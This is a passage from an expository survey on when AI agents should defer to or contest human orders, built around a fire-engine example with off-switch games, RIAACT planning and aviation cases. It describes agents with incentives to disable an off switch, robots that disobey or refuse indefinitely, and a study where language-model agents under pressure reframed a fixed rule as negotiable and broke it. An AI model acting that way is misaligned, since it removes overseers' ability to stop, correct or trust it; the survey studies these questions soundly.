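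*The agent's goal is whatever is good for the person.* An agent whose goal was instead to put out as many fires as possible would achieve less of it if switched off, whatever the commander's reasons, so it would have an incentive to disable the switch.

*The agent is uncertain about what is good for the person.* If the agent is certain that the firebreak will help, it learns nothing useful by waiting for the commander's permission, and any chance that the commander will wrongly refuse makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty will wait only for a perfectly rational person.

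*The person's choice depends on the value of the action.* If the commander pressed the switch at random, the choice would carry no information about the action, and waiting would never be worth more than the better of the other two options. If the commander makes the right choice with probability *h*, waiting in the firebreak example is worth 5*h* − 1.5, which exceeds 2 only if *h* is above 0.7. The agent's own plan is right 70 per cent of the time, so waiting is better only if the commander is more likely to be right than the agent, as in the disagreement calculation.

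Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this limit with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise or respond to a fault in its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

*In the game, the person answers instantly.* Waiting for the perfect commander gains 1.5 buildings, but any buildings that burned during a real wait would reduce that gain.

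Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide by itself.

#### People who make small mistakes

Real people make more mistakes when little depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a person who lets the action go ahead with probability

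1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)).

The person nearly always chooses correctly when β is close to zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. Mistakes are rare when the magnitude of *U* is large compared with β.

If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

σ² × *k* − |μ| × *c*.

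Here *c* is the probability that the person will reverse the robot's best guess, and *k* is the average rate at which the probability of permission rises with *U*. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's reversals aren't random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were. More uncertainty therefore favours waiting. Acting is favoured when the robot strongly believes the action is good, or when the person's choices hardly respond to the action's value.

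Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A fire engine that was equally uncertain about everything, for example, would have no basis for proposing one firebreak over another.

#### Later versions of the game

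*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first determines the action's value and only the human learns it. That assumption does not hold in DEFACTO, where the agents know things the person doesn't.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person and a robot that have different information. It shows that a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off, because the person's choice may be right given what the person can see but wrong given what the robot can see. Limited communication never leaves the pair worse off if they use it optimally, but it can make the robot defer less often, since one useful fact from the person may give the robot enough information to act alone.

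In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the value of its options from it. The robot again has no reason to disable the switch if the human is fully rational. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if its estimates include uncertainty, and even then it may go ahead without permission. The game covers only a single exchange.

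### Orders as evidence of what a person wants

An agent can learn more about what a commander wants from all the orders given during a fire than from the latest one alone. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) compares a robot that carries out each order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate.

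The argument assumes that a person's preferences stay the same and that the person's orders usually reflect them but are sometimes mistaken. It also assumes that the robot knows which features of a situation the person cares about and how often the person makes mistakes. Under these assumptions, a robot that makes the best use of the orders does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The two behave identically if the person never makes mistakes, but otherwise some disobedience improves the result.

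Suppose a commander's first nineteen orders sent fire engines to protect schools before warehouses, but the twentieth sends an engine past a burning school to a warehouse. An obedient engine goes to the warehouse, while one that has learned from the earlier orders may infer that the commander tapped the wrong building and go to the school.

But the warehouse may be full of gas cylinders. If the agent's model of the commander's preferences doesn't account for explosive contents, the agent will mistake a sound order for an error. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots disobeyed too much when their models lacked features that mattered to the person, and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant features in their models were more obedient and did less harm.

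Milli and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. A robot that has received only a few orders has little information about the person, so it should nearly always obey if its model is sound. Frequent disobedience at this stage suggests that the model is faulty, and the robot should then return to following orders. Milli and colleagues favour robots that can disobey but tend to obey.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines how a programming error can lead an agent to ignore a shutdown instruction. In the off-switch game, an agent defers because it treats the instruction as information about its goal. If its programmers made an error in the set of goals it considers possible, the instruction may no longer seem informative, and the agent loses its reason to comply. People most need the off switch when the agent has this kind of error, which is a reason to build in some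 obedience that does not depend on the agent's model.

### Responsibility and authority

Besides accuracy, accountability is a reason to follow an instruction. A fire commander has to explain decisions to an inquiry. If the agent controlling a fire engine overrides an order and a building burns down, the inquiry has to work out whether the commander, the fire service or the agent's designers were responsible. Consistent obedience makes that easier, but the designers would still have to explain why the agent followed an order into a street that its camera showed was blocked.

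Some decisions have no right answer independent of the person giving the order, so the disagreement calculation has no accuracy to compare. For example, when there are too few fire engines to save two neighbourhoods, the choice between them depends partly on what people owe each other. Schurr and colleagues accept that people must be allowed to make certain decisions for moral or political reasons, even if agents could make them faster.

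The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if you are likely to act on the reasons that apply to you better by following its directives than by relying on your own judgement. When the aim is to be right, this is close to the rule that the more accurate party should decide. Raz adds that a legitimate directive replaces your own weighing of those reasons. If the engine's agent reconsidered every order and obeyed only those it agreed with, it would not benefit from the commander's better judgement.

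Raz distinguishes a clear mistake from a great one, using the example of adding up a long list of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, although the error may be tiny. A total that is out by thousands may look normal until someone repeats the sum. Raz leaves open whether a clear mistake removes the duty to obey, but the distinction suggests a practical limit on an agent's obedience. The agent could override an order when it can identify the mistake without repeating the commander's reasoning, such as an order to drive through a collapsed wall. It could still obey an order to fight the smaller of two fires, even if it would have chosen the other one. Users or designers can also set some limits beforehand, as the users of Electric Elves did when they forbade certain actions.

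### Orders to act and orders to stop

The off-switch game concerns an order to stop, and the case for obeying such an order is usually stronger than for an order to act. A commander who wrongly stops the engine from making a firebreak can change the order a minute later, but wrongly ordering the firebreak destroys the house permanently.

Suppose that obeying a mistaken stop order loses one building through delay, and that ignoring a correct one loses ten. The agent should override the order only if the chance that it is correct is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the agent and the commander make mistakes independently, and the commander is right 70 per cent of the time, the agent would have to be right 96 per cent of the time to justify overriding. If the two losses were equal, 70 per cent would be enough.

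People want to be able to stop a machine partly in case its estimates are wrong, and even an agent that calculates its own accuracy at 96 per cent may be wrong about that figure. If the agent obeys a stop order only when its own calculation recommends stopping, the order will not protect people when that calculation is wrong. An order to act gives no comparable protection, and it can direct a correctly working agent to do harm.

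However, stopping is sometimes harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign switching off a value of zero by convention, but a fire engine that stops pumping while a crew is inside the building could kill the crew. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Designers of such systems have to decide in advance what the agent will do when it is ordered to stop.

### Asimov's laws in a team

In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov ranked the laws that robots must follow. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. After unexpected failures in teams of people and agents, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, tried to use these two laws to guarantee acceptable behaviour in such teams. They identified three difficulties: Asimov wrote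 about one robot and one person, he left terms such as "harm" abstract, and real agents have to apply the laws without perfect information.

All three difficulties arise in the fire example. An order that moves an engine away from one crew to help another protects some people and exposes others, so the agent cannot judge the harm by considering only one person. If harm includes the loss of a building, almost every disagreement about fires becomes a First Law case, and the agent rarely has to obey an order it thinks is wrong. If harm means only injury to people, the agent has to obey an order even when it expects ten empty warehouses to burn down as a result. The agent may also not know whether a building is empty. Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues made this uncertainty their main concern, and argued that agents must detect and overcome it to keep to the laws.

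In RIAACT, Schurr and colleagues used a threshold so that an agent treats a human decision as an inconsistency only if it expects the decision to reduce the team's average result substantially. If the expected harm is smaller, or the agent has too little information to object, it carries out the decision. The agent still has to estimate the harm to apply this threshold.

Asimov's order of priority also conflicts with the argument for stop orders. A robot that must not allow harm through inaction has to refuse an order to switch off whenever it believes people will be hurt without it. If it overestimates its usefulness, it will refuse when it should switch off.

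### Two cases from aviation

Aviation has had to settle these questions for people and machines with only seconds to act. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing courses at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by the German accident investigation bureau, BFU, a controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

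Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate by radio to give compatible instructions, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was advising a climb, and another crew member answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the first automatic instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

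The BFU gave two immediate causes. Air traffic control had not noticed in time that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the automatic instruction. The BFU also found that the rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important protections against collision, and the automatic system as an additional aid.

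The crew's deference to the controller was therefore understandable, but it was fatal. The controller did not know what the automatic systems had advised, because their instructions did not appear on his screen. Better estimates of accuracy would not have been enough to resolve the conflict, because the right choice for the Tupolev depended on what the Boeing's crew was doing. Either aircraft could safely have descended if the other had climbed. The Boeing's crew was following its own system and had no reason to expect that the Tupolev's crew would not do the same.

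A team can therefore do better by following a shared rule about whose instruction takes priority than by relying on each member's best judgement. The BFU recommended that pilots follow the automatic instruction even if it contradicts a controller, and the International Civil Aviation Organization put that rule into its procedures, with an exception if compliance would endanger the aircraft. Under the organisation's procedures, a controller is not responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of others while the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow such an instruction. This partly answers the objection about accountability, because responsibility moves with control.

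The US Air Force introduced automatic ground-collision avoidance on F-16 fighters in 2014. Swihart and colleagues describe the system in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (2011). While the pilot flies, the software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When almost no margin remains, the software takes control, carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

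The designers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though the system exists to prevent crashes, because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose. Software that took over whenever the ground was near would make the aircraft less useful and perhaps more dangerous. The software therefore waits until a pilot who was in control would almost certainly have pulled up already. The pilot can also override it.

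An override of this kind is consistent with the off-switch argument because there is hardly any doubt that the pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. A pilot who is still diving at that point has probably lost consciousness or become disoriented, and so cannot respond to a request for permission. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count leaves out any missions the system disrupted, but it is better evidence than most claims about accidents prevented, because flight records can show whether an aircraft was about to hit the ground.

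The fire engine's agent could use similar software to refuse an order to drive into a collapsed wall, because it can calculate the result, which nobody would want. Few of its decisions are this clear. The calculation would not help it decide, for example, whether the commander was wrong to send it to the smaller fire.

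## Settling a disagreement before a deadline

An agent that thinks an order is wrong can obey it, override it, or tell the commander what it knows, such as that the wall has fallen, and see whether the order changes. But the agent doesn't know how long that conversation will take. If the fire reaches the next roof while they are still talking, the team may lose more than it would have by following the order.

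RIAACT, short for Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time, is a method for planning discussions between a human and an agent who disagree. Schurr and colleagues first described it in 2008. In *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains* (2009), Schurr, Marecki and Tambe extended it so that the agent can break off a discussion when time runs short. RIAACT builds on the transfer-of-control strategies of Scerri and colleagues, in which a human decision is final.

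### States and actions

RIAACT plans one team decision at a time, such as how to divide six fire engines among several fires. At any moment, the decision is in one of seven states.

| State | Symbol | In the fire case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has autonomy | Aa | The agents have control but have not decided |
| Human has autonomy | Ha | The commander has control but has not decided |
| Agent decision consistent | Adc | The agents have decided and the commander agrees |
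| Agent decision inconsistent | Adi | The agents have decided and the commander disagrees |
| Human decision consistent | Hdc | The commander has decided, and the agents expect it to help or know too little to object |
| Human decision inconsistent | Hdi | The commander has decided, and the agents expect it to harm the team's result substantially |
| Finished | Finish | The engines have carried out the decision |

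Five actions move the decision between these states. *Transfer* passes control from the agents to the commander or back. *Decide* produces a decision, which is either consistent or inconsistent. *Resolve* is the discussion, which makes an inconsistent decision consistent if it succeeds. *Execute* carries out the current decision, whether or not everyone agrees with it. *Interrupt*, which the 2009 version added, breaks off an action already under way.

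Some objections aren't worth raising because they take time to discuss and don't change the order. For example, the agents may object because they don't know about the hospital. The tests of RIAACT therefore include a probability that raising an inconsistency will change the decision.

Several of the six agents may notice the same problem with an order. RIAACT treats the discussion with the commander as a joint action. The agent that detects the problem commits the whole team to the discussion, so the commander doesn't hear the same objection from several agents. Any agent that finds that the discussion has succeeded, or can no longer succeed, tells the others. Schurr and colleagues used a decision process only to plan the interaction with the human and left coordination among the agents to existing teamwork methods, because planning both together would have taken too much computation.

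RIAACT's planner needs only the likely length of the discussion between the two sides and the value of the decision before and after it. RIAACT does not specify how they discuss the decision. They might talk by radio, or the agent might send a photograph of the blocked street with the order attached.

### The published scenario

In the scenario Schurr and colleagues used, up to ten buildings can catch fire, and the reward is the number of buildings saved. The reward depends on who made the decision and whether the other side agrees with it.

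| Who decided | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 7.5 |
| Agents | 6 | 5 |

The team earns this reward only if it carries out the decision before the deadline, and otherwise earns nothing. Half of each side's decisions are consistent. The agents' own actions take half a second on average. The human takes three seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of one second. The rewards here are from 2009. The 2008 paper gives 6 instead of 10 for a consistent human decision, which is probably a misprint, because discussing an order worth 7.5 would then only reduce its value.

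Without any discussion, the human's decisions are worth 8.75 on average and the agents' are worth 5.5. In the 2008 results, agents that have control should hand the decision to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain. If the human has control and has not begun to decide, the agents should take over when 3.6 seconds remain.

These times follow mainly from how long the human needs. With 3.6 seconds left, the chance that the human will decide and the engines will act in time is about 55 per cent, which is worth 0.55 × 8.75 = 4.8 buildings. The agents need three quick steps to take over, decide and act, and their chance of finishing in time is about 97 per cent, which is worth 0.97 × 5.5 = 5.3 buildings. By this calculation the two options are equal at about 3.8 seconds, close to the published figure.

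A discussion is much slower. Schurr and colleagues modelled its length as a normal distribution with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. If the commander objects to the agents' decision, carrying it out anyway is worth 5. A successful discussion raises that to 6, but the team gets nothing if the discussion overruns and the agents cannot break it off. The discussion is therefore worth starting only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent. With impossible negative lengths excluded, a discussion has an 83 per cent chance of ending within 14.0 seconds. Carrying out the decision adds about half a second, so the team needs about 14.5 seconds, close to the published threshold of 14.8.

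The agents have more to gain by questioning an order from the commander, because success raises its value from 7.5 to 10. A 75 per cent chance of finishing the discussion is enough to justify an objection, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 13 seconds. If only half of all objections changed the order, a completed discussion would be worth 8.75 on average, and the threshold would rise to about 15 seconds. At 30 per cent, it would be about 16 seconds.

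### Why the planner needs a continuous clock

The decision processes in earlier sections divide time into steps, and an agent can act only at the start of each step. Suppose the steps last five seconds, so the agent can act when 15, 10 or 5 seconds remain. If it detects an inconsistency with 14.9 seconds left, it should start the discussion at once, but it can't act until 10 seconds remain, which is too late. If it detects one with 19 seconds left, it has to wait until 15, which lowers the expected value of discussing the agents' decision from 5.9 buildings to 5.3, leaving out the time needed to carry it out.

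Shorter steps solve this problem but multiply the states. With steps of a tenth of a second, a 20-second plan has 200 moments, and seven states at each moment make 1,400, which is manageable for one decision. But if the agent must also track how long a discussion has lasted, each inconsistent state becomes about 20,000 states, one for each combination of time elapsed and time left. If one process covered six such decisions jointly, even the original 1,400 states would become 1,400⁶, or more than a billion billion.

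The time-dependent Markov decision process, which Boyan and Littman introduced in 2000, keeps the clock separate from the state. The model is defined by ⟨S, A, P, D, R⟩. S, A and P are the states, actions and transition probabilities, as before. D gives a probability distribution for how long each transition takes, and R gives the reward, which can depend on when the transition finishes. The policy depends on both the state and the time remaining.

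If *t* is the time remaining, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ∫₀ᵗ d(u) [R(t − u) + V(s′, t − u)] du.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and d(u) is the probability density that the action takes *u* seconds. R(t − u) is the reward for finishing with t − u seconds left. V is the value of the best action from then on. The integral stops at *t* because an action that finishes after the deadline earns nothing.

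Solving the process gives a curve for each action in each state, showing the action's value at every amount of time remaining. The agent takes the action with the highest curve, and the switching times are the points where two curves cross. In Adi, for example, the curve for *resolve* rises above the curve for *execute* at 14.8 seconds.

Schurr and colleagues distinguish this model from the older semi-Markov decision process, which also allows actions of uncertain length. The older model's policy depends only on the state, so it cannot prescribe discussion with 20 seconds left and immediate action with five seconds left in the same state.

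### Breaking off a discussion

In an ordinary time-dependent process, an agent has to finish any action it starts, which is why the 14.8-second threshold is so long compared with the average discussion, which lasts nine seconds. The 2009 paper introduced an interruptible version of the process, in which the agent can stop an action at any moment and do something else. A time-out applies the same kind of interruption to a person who is taking too long to decide.

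The table shows what this is worth when the agents object to the commander's order. It assumes that every completed discussion succeeds and leaves out the time needed to carry out a decision.

| Seconds left | Chance that the discussion ends in time | Follow the order at once | Discuss without breaking off | Discuss and break off if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 7.5 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 56% | 7.5 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
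| 15 | 88% | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 99% | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With 10 seconds left before the deadline, discussing an order is worse than obeying it immediately if the agents must finish the discussion, but considerably better if they can stop and obey. With 20 seconds left, being able to stop adds almost no benefit.

A discussion isn't always worth starting, because the agents have to leave the engines time to act. If engines could act instantly, the agents could always start one and break it off at the last moment. The stopping rule for time-outs applies here too, except that the agents are waiting for agreement rather than an answer, and the wait cost is the loss of time to act.

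Reaching agreement on the agents' disputed decision gains the team about one building. Carrying out the decision takes half a second on average but occasionally much longer. With three seconds left, delay loses the team about 0.02 buildings per second. That rate rises to about 0.18 with two seconds left and 1.35 with one. If the chance of agreement is about 18 per cent per second, the agents should stop trying to agree when two seconds remain, because the expected loss from waiting then matches the expected gain.

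#### Chains of exponential phases

The chance of agreement is close to zero in the first second of discussion, when the agent has barely explained the problem, and rises later. An exact plan would therefore need to track both the time left and the time already spent talking.

If the length of an activity follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it ends in the next second stays the same however long it has lasted, so the planner can ignore the time already spent. But a discussion whose length followed this distribution would be more likely to end in its first second than in any other, which is unrealistic.

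The solution is to represent the discussion as several exponential phases in a row, which in the simplest version all have the same average length. If *n* such phases have a total mean of *m* seconds, the standard deviation of the total is *m* ÷ √*n*, so the number of phases needed is roughly (mean ÷ standard deviation)². For the nine-second discussion, this is (9 ÷ 5)² = 3.24. Three phases averaging three seconds each give a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.2 seconds.

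A discussion needs more phases when its length is more predictable. One that takes 12 seconds on average needs four phases if the standard deviation is 6 seconds, and 36 if it is 2 seconds. The phases bring back some of the extra states that continuous time was meant to remove.

More general chains can have phases of different lengths and allow the activity to end early. *Stochastic dynamic job scheduling with interruptible setup and processing times* (2025) notes that such chains can approximate any continuous distribution as closely as required. Younes and Simmons (2004) used them in *Solving generalized semi-Markov decision processes using continuous phase-type distributions* to turn a problem with arbitrary durations into an ordinary decision process. Their plans were better than those from standard semi-Markov methods. RIAACT uses a solver based on the same idea. Marecki, Koenig and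 Tambe developed it in *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources* for plans with deadlines or limited battery power. Schurr and colleagues chose it because it was the fastest available.

The phases are a mathematical device, and nothing in a real conversation marks the end of one. As *Planning and Execution with Phase Transitions* points out, an agent following such a plan has to estimate the probability of each phase from what it observes. In the three-phase example, a discussion still going after three seconds has a 20 per cent chance of being in the last phase, and one still going after nine seconds has a 53 per cent chance. Since only the last phase can end the discussion, the chance of agreement in the next second rises over the same period from about 7 to about 18 per cent.

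Under the published policy with interruption, the agents discuss their disputed decision if at least 5.2 seconds remain, instead of 14.8. With less time, they would have to break off before the discussion had much chance of succeeding. The three-phase version with an instant break-off gives a threshold of about 4.4 seconds, so those two features account for most of the published figure.

### Accepting, rejecting and resolving

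Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO, where people had sometimes made the agents' results worse. They replaced the person with a simulated human so that they could repeat the runs. The simulated human had already given six fire engines an order that the agents objected to, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. One set of agents always accepted the order, another always rejected it, and a third followed RIAACT. The researchers tested each strategy with five distributions of discussion length, running each combination 50 times.

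When half of all objections were useful, RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule. Its advantage shrank as discussions got longer. The difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.016) when discussions averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, where it may have been smallest.

This result from the 2008 paper is hard to reconcile with its model, which has no *interrupt* action. By the calculation above, agents that cannot interrupt a nine-second discussion should not start one with only 8.7 seconds left. They should follow the order at once, like the agents that always accepted. The simulated agents may already have been able to interrupt a discussion, or missing the deadline may have done less damage in the simulation than in the model.

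In one setting of the 2009 tests, agents that could interrupt a discussion saved 3.2 more buildings than agents that could not. This is a large gain, since at most ten buildings could burn in the scenario.

When only 30 per cent of objections were useful, however, RIAACT did worse than always accepting the order. An example with one invented number shows how this can happen. With 8.7 seconds left, a nine-second discussion has a 46 per cent chance of finishing. If finishing always changed the order, the expected gain would be 0.46 × 2.5 = 1.14 buildings. If only 30 per cent of objections are useful, the gain falls to 0.34 buildings. The discussion takes 7.2 seconds on average, counting those the agents break off at the deadline. If the fire destroys 0.05 buildings per second, that delay loses 0.36 buildings, slightly more than the discussion gains.

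| Share of objections that change the order | Expected gain | Loss from delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.36 | +0.21 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.02 |

RIAACT's rewards stay constant until the deadline and then drop to zero, so its planner would not account for the loss from delay in this example. It would also overestimate the gain if it assumed that every completed discussion succeeds. To use the method safely, an agent therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often its objections change anything.

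The simulated human limits what these tests can establish. The researchers chose the distribution of times it took to discuss an order and how often it changed its mind. A real commander might answer faster with practice, or stop listening after several pointless objections. The researchers also assumed the rewards, so the tests do not show that agreed decisions are worth a third more than disputed ones.

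The model also assumes that the agents always know which state the decision is in. In practice, a commander who says nothing about the agents' choice may agree with it or may not have seen it. Another assumption is that *resolve* can always succeed given enough time. Some disagreements can't be resolved, for example when the two sides value the two neighbourhoods differently, and discussing them could use up all the time available.

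### Later work on contesting instructions

Researchers have since studied what an agent should say when it disagrees, when it should refuse, and how people respond under pressure, mostly as separate problems. What the agent should say matters for the deadline because some disagreements take longer to settle than others. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a fact, which calls for inquiry, from competing plans, which call for deliberation, and conflicting interests, which may need negotiation. If the commander doesn't know that the wall has fallen, one photograph may settle it. A choice between two fires takes longer, because both sides may have relevant information.

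Mirsky and colleagues criticise systems in which language models debate for a fixed number of rounds, because a round limit does not show whether the debate has achieved its purpose. They recommend dialogue protocols from argumentation research, which specify the allowed moves and the conditions for ending a conversation. They also recommend model reconciliation, in which an agent compares its model of the task with the person's and explains the differences that matter. For example, the fire engine's agent would mention the wall and leave out its estimate of the wind. This could shorten the discussion, but only if the agent is right about what the commander already knows. Similarly, when a language model extracts the arguments from ordinary speech, the protocols' formal guarantees hold only if it extracts them correctly.

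#### Agents that can only refuse

*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009) describes a robot that compares its leader's instruction with the goal the instruction is meant to serve, then has to find the course that is best for the team and acceptable to the leader. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) recounts a five-step model for deciding when to override a person, designed for assistants such as guide robots. It also argues that the form of disobedience should fit the agent's level of autonomy. A fire engine with little autonomy might therefore be allowed to decline an order but not to choose another fire.

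*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the decision to refuse as a game based on a guide dog and its handler. The leader proposes an action, which happens if the follower obeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes. Both the leader's and the follower's knowledge matter, because the leader can tell whether an action reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses a point for obeying one or for blocking any other action. It gains nothing when the leader reaches the goal.

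If the goal is reachable, the best strategies for the two sides lead there without harm. But the game can also contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, which are sets of situations from which no harmless action leads towards the goal. In a safety trap, the follower can keep blocking harmful actions forever. For example, if a fire engine's only remaining routes led through collapsed streets, its agent could correctly refuse each one while the building burned down.

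The game has no deadline and its environment never changes, so the follower loses no time by refusing. The follower also cannot explain its refusals. If it could, an engine in a safety trap could end the deadlock by telling the commander that every route is blocked and proposing a different fire. Hornig and Mirsky mention alternative actions and changing environments as possible extensions.

#### Several disagreements at once

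RIAACT handles one decision at a time, but a commander may face objections to several orders at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that when software agents share one person, no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting.

The paper proposes a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated problems with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than under three common rules for when to ask. These results do not apply directly to objections, because in the paper's model the person's answers are always correct. But they suggest that the fire engines should not take turns in the order they noticed a problem.

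#### Interrupting at the right moment

A software agent's design may also prevent it from breaking off at the right moment. *Engagement Process* (2026) compares an agent that can interrupt its work at any clock tick with one that runs in a loop and can reconsider only when it finishes a module. In the test task, a patrolling agent has to decide whether to leave a half-finished checkpoint when an alarm goes off. One hand-written set of rules for the loop lets the agent leave during certain phases only if the alarm has at most six or eight ticks left.

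Such rules are simple, but a designer would have to adjust them whenever the task's deadlines, rewards or phase lengths changed. RIAACT's switching times depend on the same kinds of quantities, but its planner can recalculate those times.

#### People who hear an objection under pressure

In RIAACT, a discussion can improve a decision or leave it unchanged. Experiments with medical staff suggest that it can also make a correct decision worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The advice improved accuracy overall. It corrected 29 wrong judgements, but incorrect advice also overturned 38 correct ones.

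Time pressure did not significantly change overall accuracy. But among the judgements that wrong advice had overturned, the average error was 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it, though this comparison rests on only 38 cases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to report on the same experiment, measured how far people moved towards the advice, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, a small but statistically significant change among 28 participants.

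If fire commanders respond the same way, they may be more likely to change an order when an objection comes seconds before a deadline, and less likely to examine the objection properly. An agent that counted every changed order as a success would then overestimate how useful its objections were.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied AI advice for doctors in medical emergencies. The advice improved diagnostic accuracy, but the researchers found it hard to decide when to give it. Waiting for more information makes advice more accurate but leaves less time to use it. They also found it hard to prompt doctors to reconsider without seeming to challenge their expertise.

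#### Agents under pressure

Urgency can also change whether a software agent objects. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) gave language-model agents a user's goal that they could reach only by breaking a fixed rule. When nothing suggested urgency, the agents refused and explained that there was no permitted route. Under high pressure and after repeated obstacles, they began to describe the rule as a negotiable guideline, and then broke it.

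This evidence comes from a qualitative study of individual cases, and the agents were breaking a standing rule, not following a doubtful order. Still, a planner such as RIAACT assumes that an agent judges an order the same way whether 20 seconds remain or five. If urgency makes a fire engine's agent less likely to recognise a problem, the agent is also less likely to reach the state in which the planner could recommend a discussion.

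## Estimating a person's speed and accuracy

In the examples so far, the fire engine's agent was given its commander's speed and accuracy. Before a real agent can plan a request, it has to estimate how likely the commander is to answer at all, how long an answer would take, and how often the commander is right about this kind of decision. It also has to estimate how much the interruption would disturb the commander's other work and how often its own choice would be right.

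### Why the estimates are uncertain

Most agents ask too few questions to measure a person's accuracy well. If the commander has been right in 16 of 20 answers, the best estimate is 80 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 58 to 92. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 250 answers, or 125 fires with two requests each. An agent that is right 75 per cent of the time could not tell from 20 answers whether the commander is more accurate than it is, which it needs to know to choose between obeying and overriding.

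Time-outs distort the estimate of a person's speed. In the earlier example of a person who might be away, replies took 16 minutes on average and the best time-out was 5.6 minutes. Replies that arrive within 5.6 minutes take only 2.3 minutes on average, so an agent that counts only those replies will overestimate the person's speed by a factor of seven. The agent should record each unanswered request as taking longer than 5.6 minutes, and record any reply that comes later.

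When the agent decides alone, nobody records what the commander would have said. Because an agent usually asks about hard choices, the recorded choices tend to be harder than the unrecorded ones. If the commander is right on 95 per cent of easy choices and 75 per cent of hard ones, an agent that asks only about hard ones will estimate the commander's accuracy at about 75 per cent, which is too low for the easy ones.

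Even the outcome may not show who was right. If the commander sends the engine to the smaller fire and it saves six buildings, nobody knows how many it would have saved at the larger one. In medicine, by contrast, a biopsy can later show whether an X-ray was read correctly.

The engine's agent can't see how much an interruption disrupts the commander's other work. The agent's own accuracy is easier to study, but tests in easy conditions can overstate it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes that an agent assess its own competence from what it knows about the world and itself, and from how well it can reason about the task and carry it out.

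### People as sources of information

One approach treats a person as a source of information that is sometimes absent and sometimes wrong. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) develops this approach for robots that lose track of where they are in an office building. The robot can ask people in nearby offices for its location, but it still decides for itself where to go.

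The method uses a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a decision process in which the agent cannot see which state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every observation. Each person has an availability α, the chance of giving any answer, and an accuracy η, the chance that an answer is correct. A request therefore has three possible results:

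correct answer: αη

wrong answer: α(1 − η)

no answer: 1 − α

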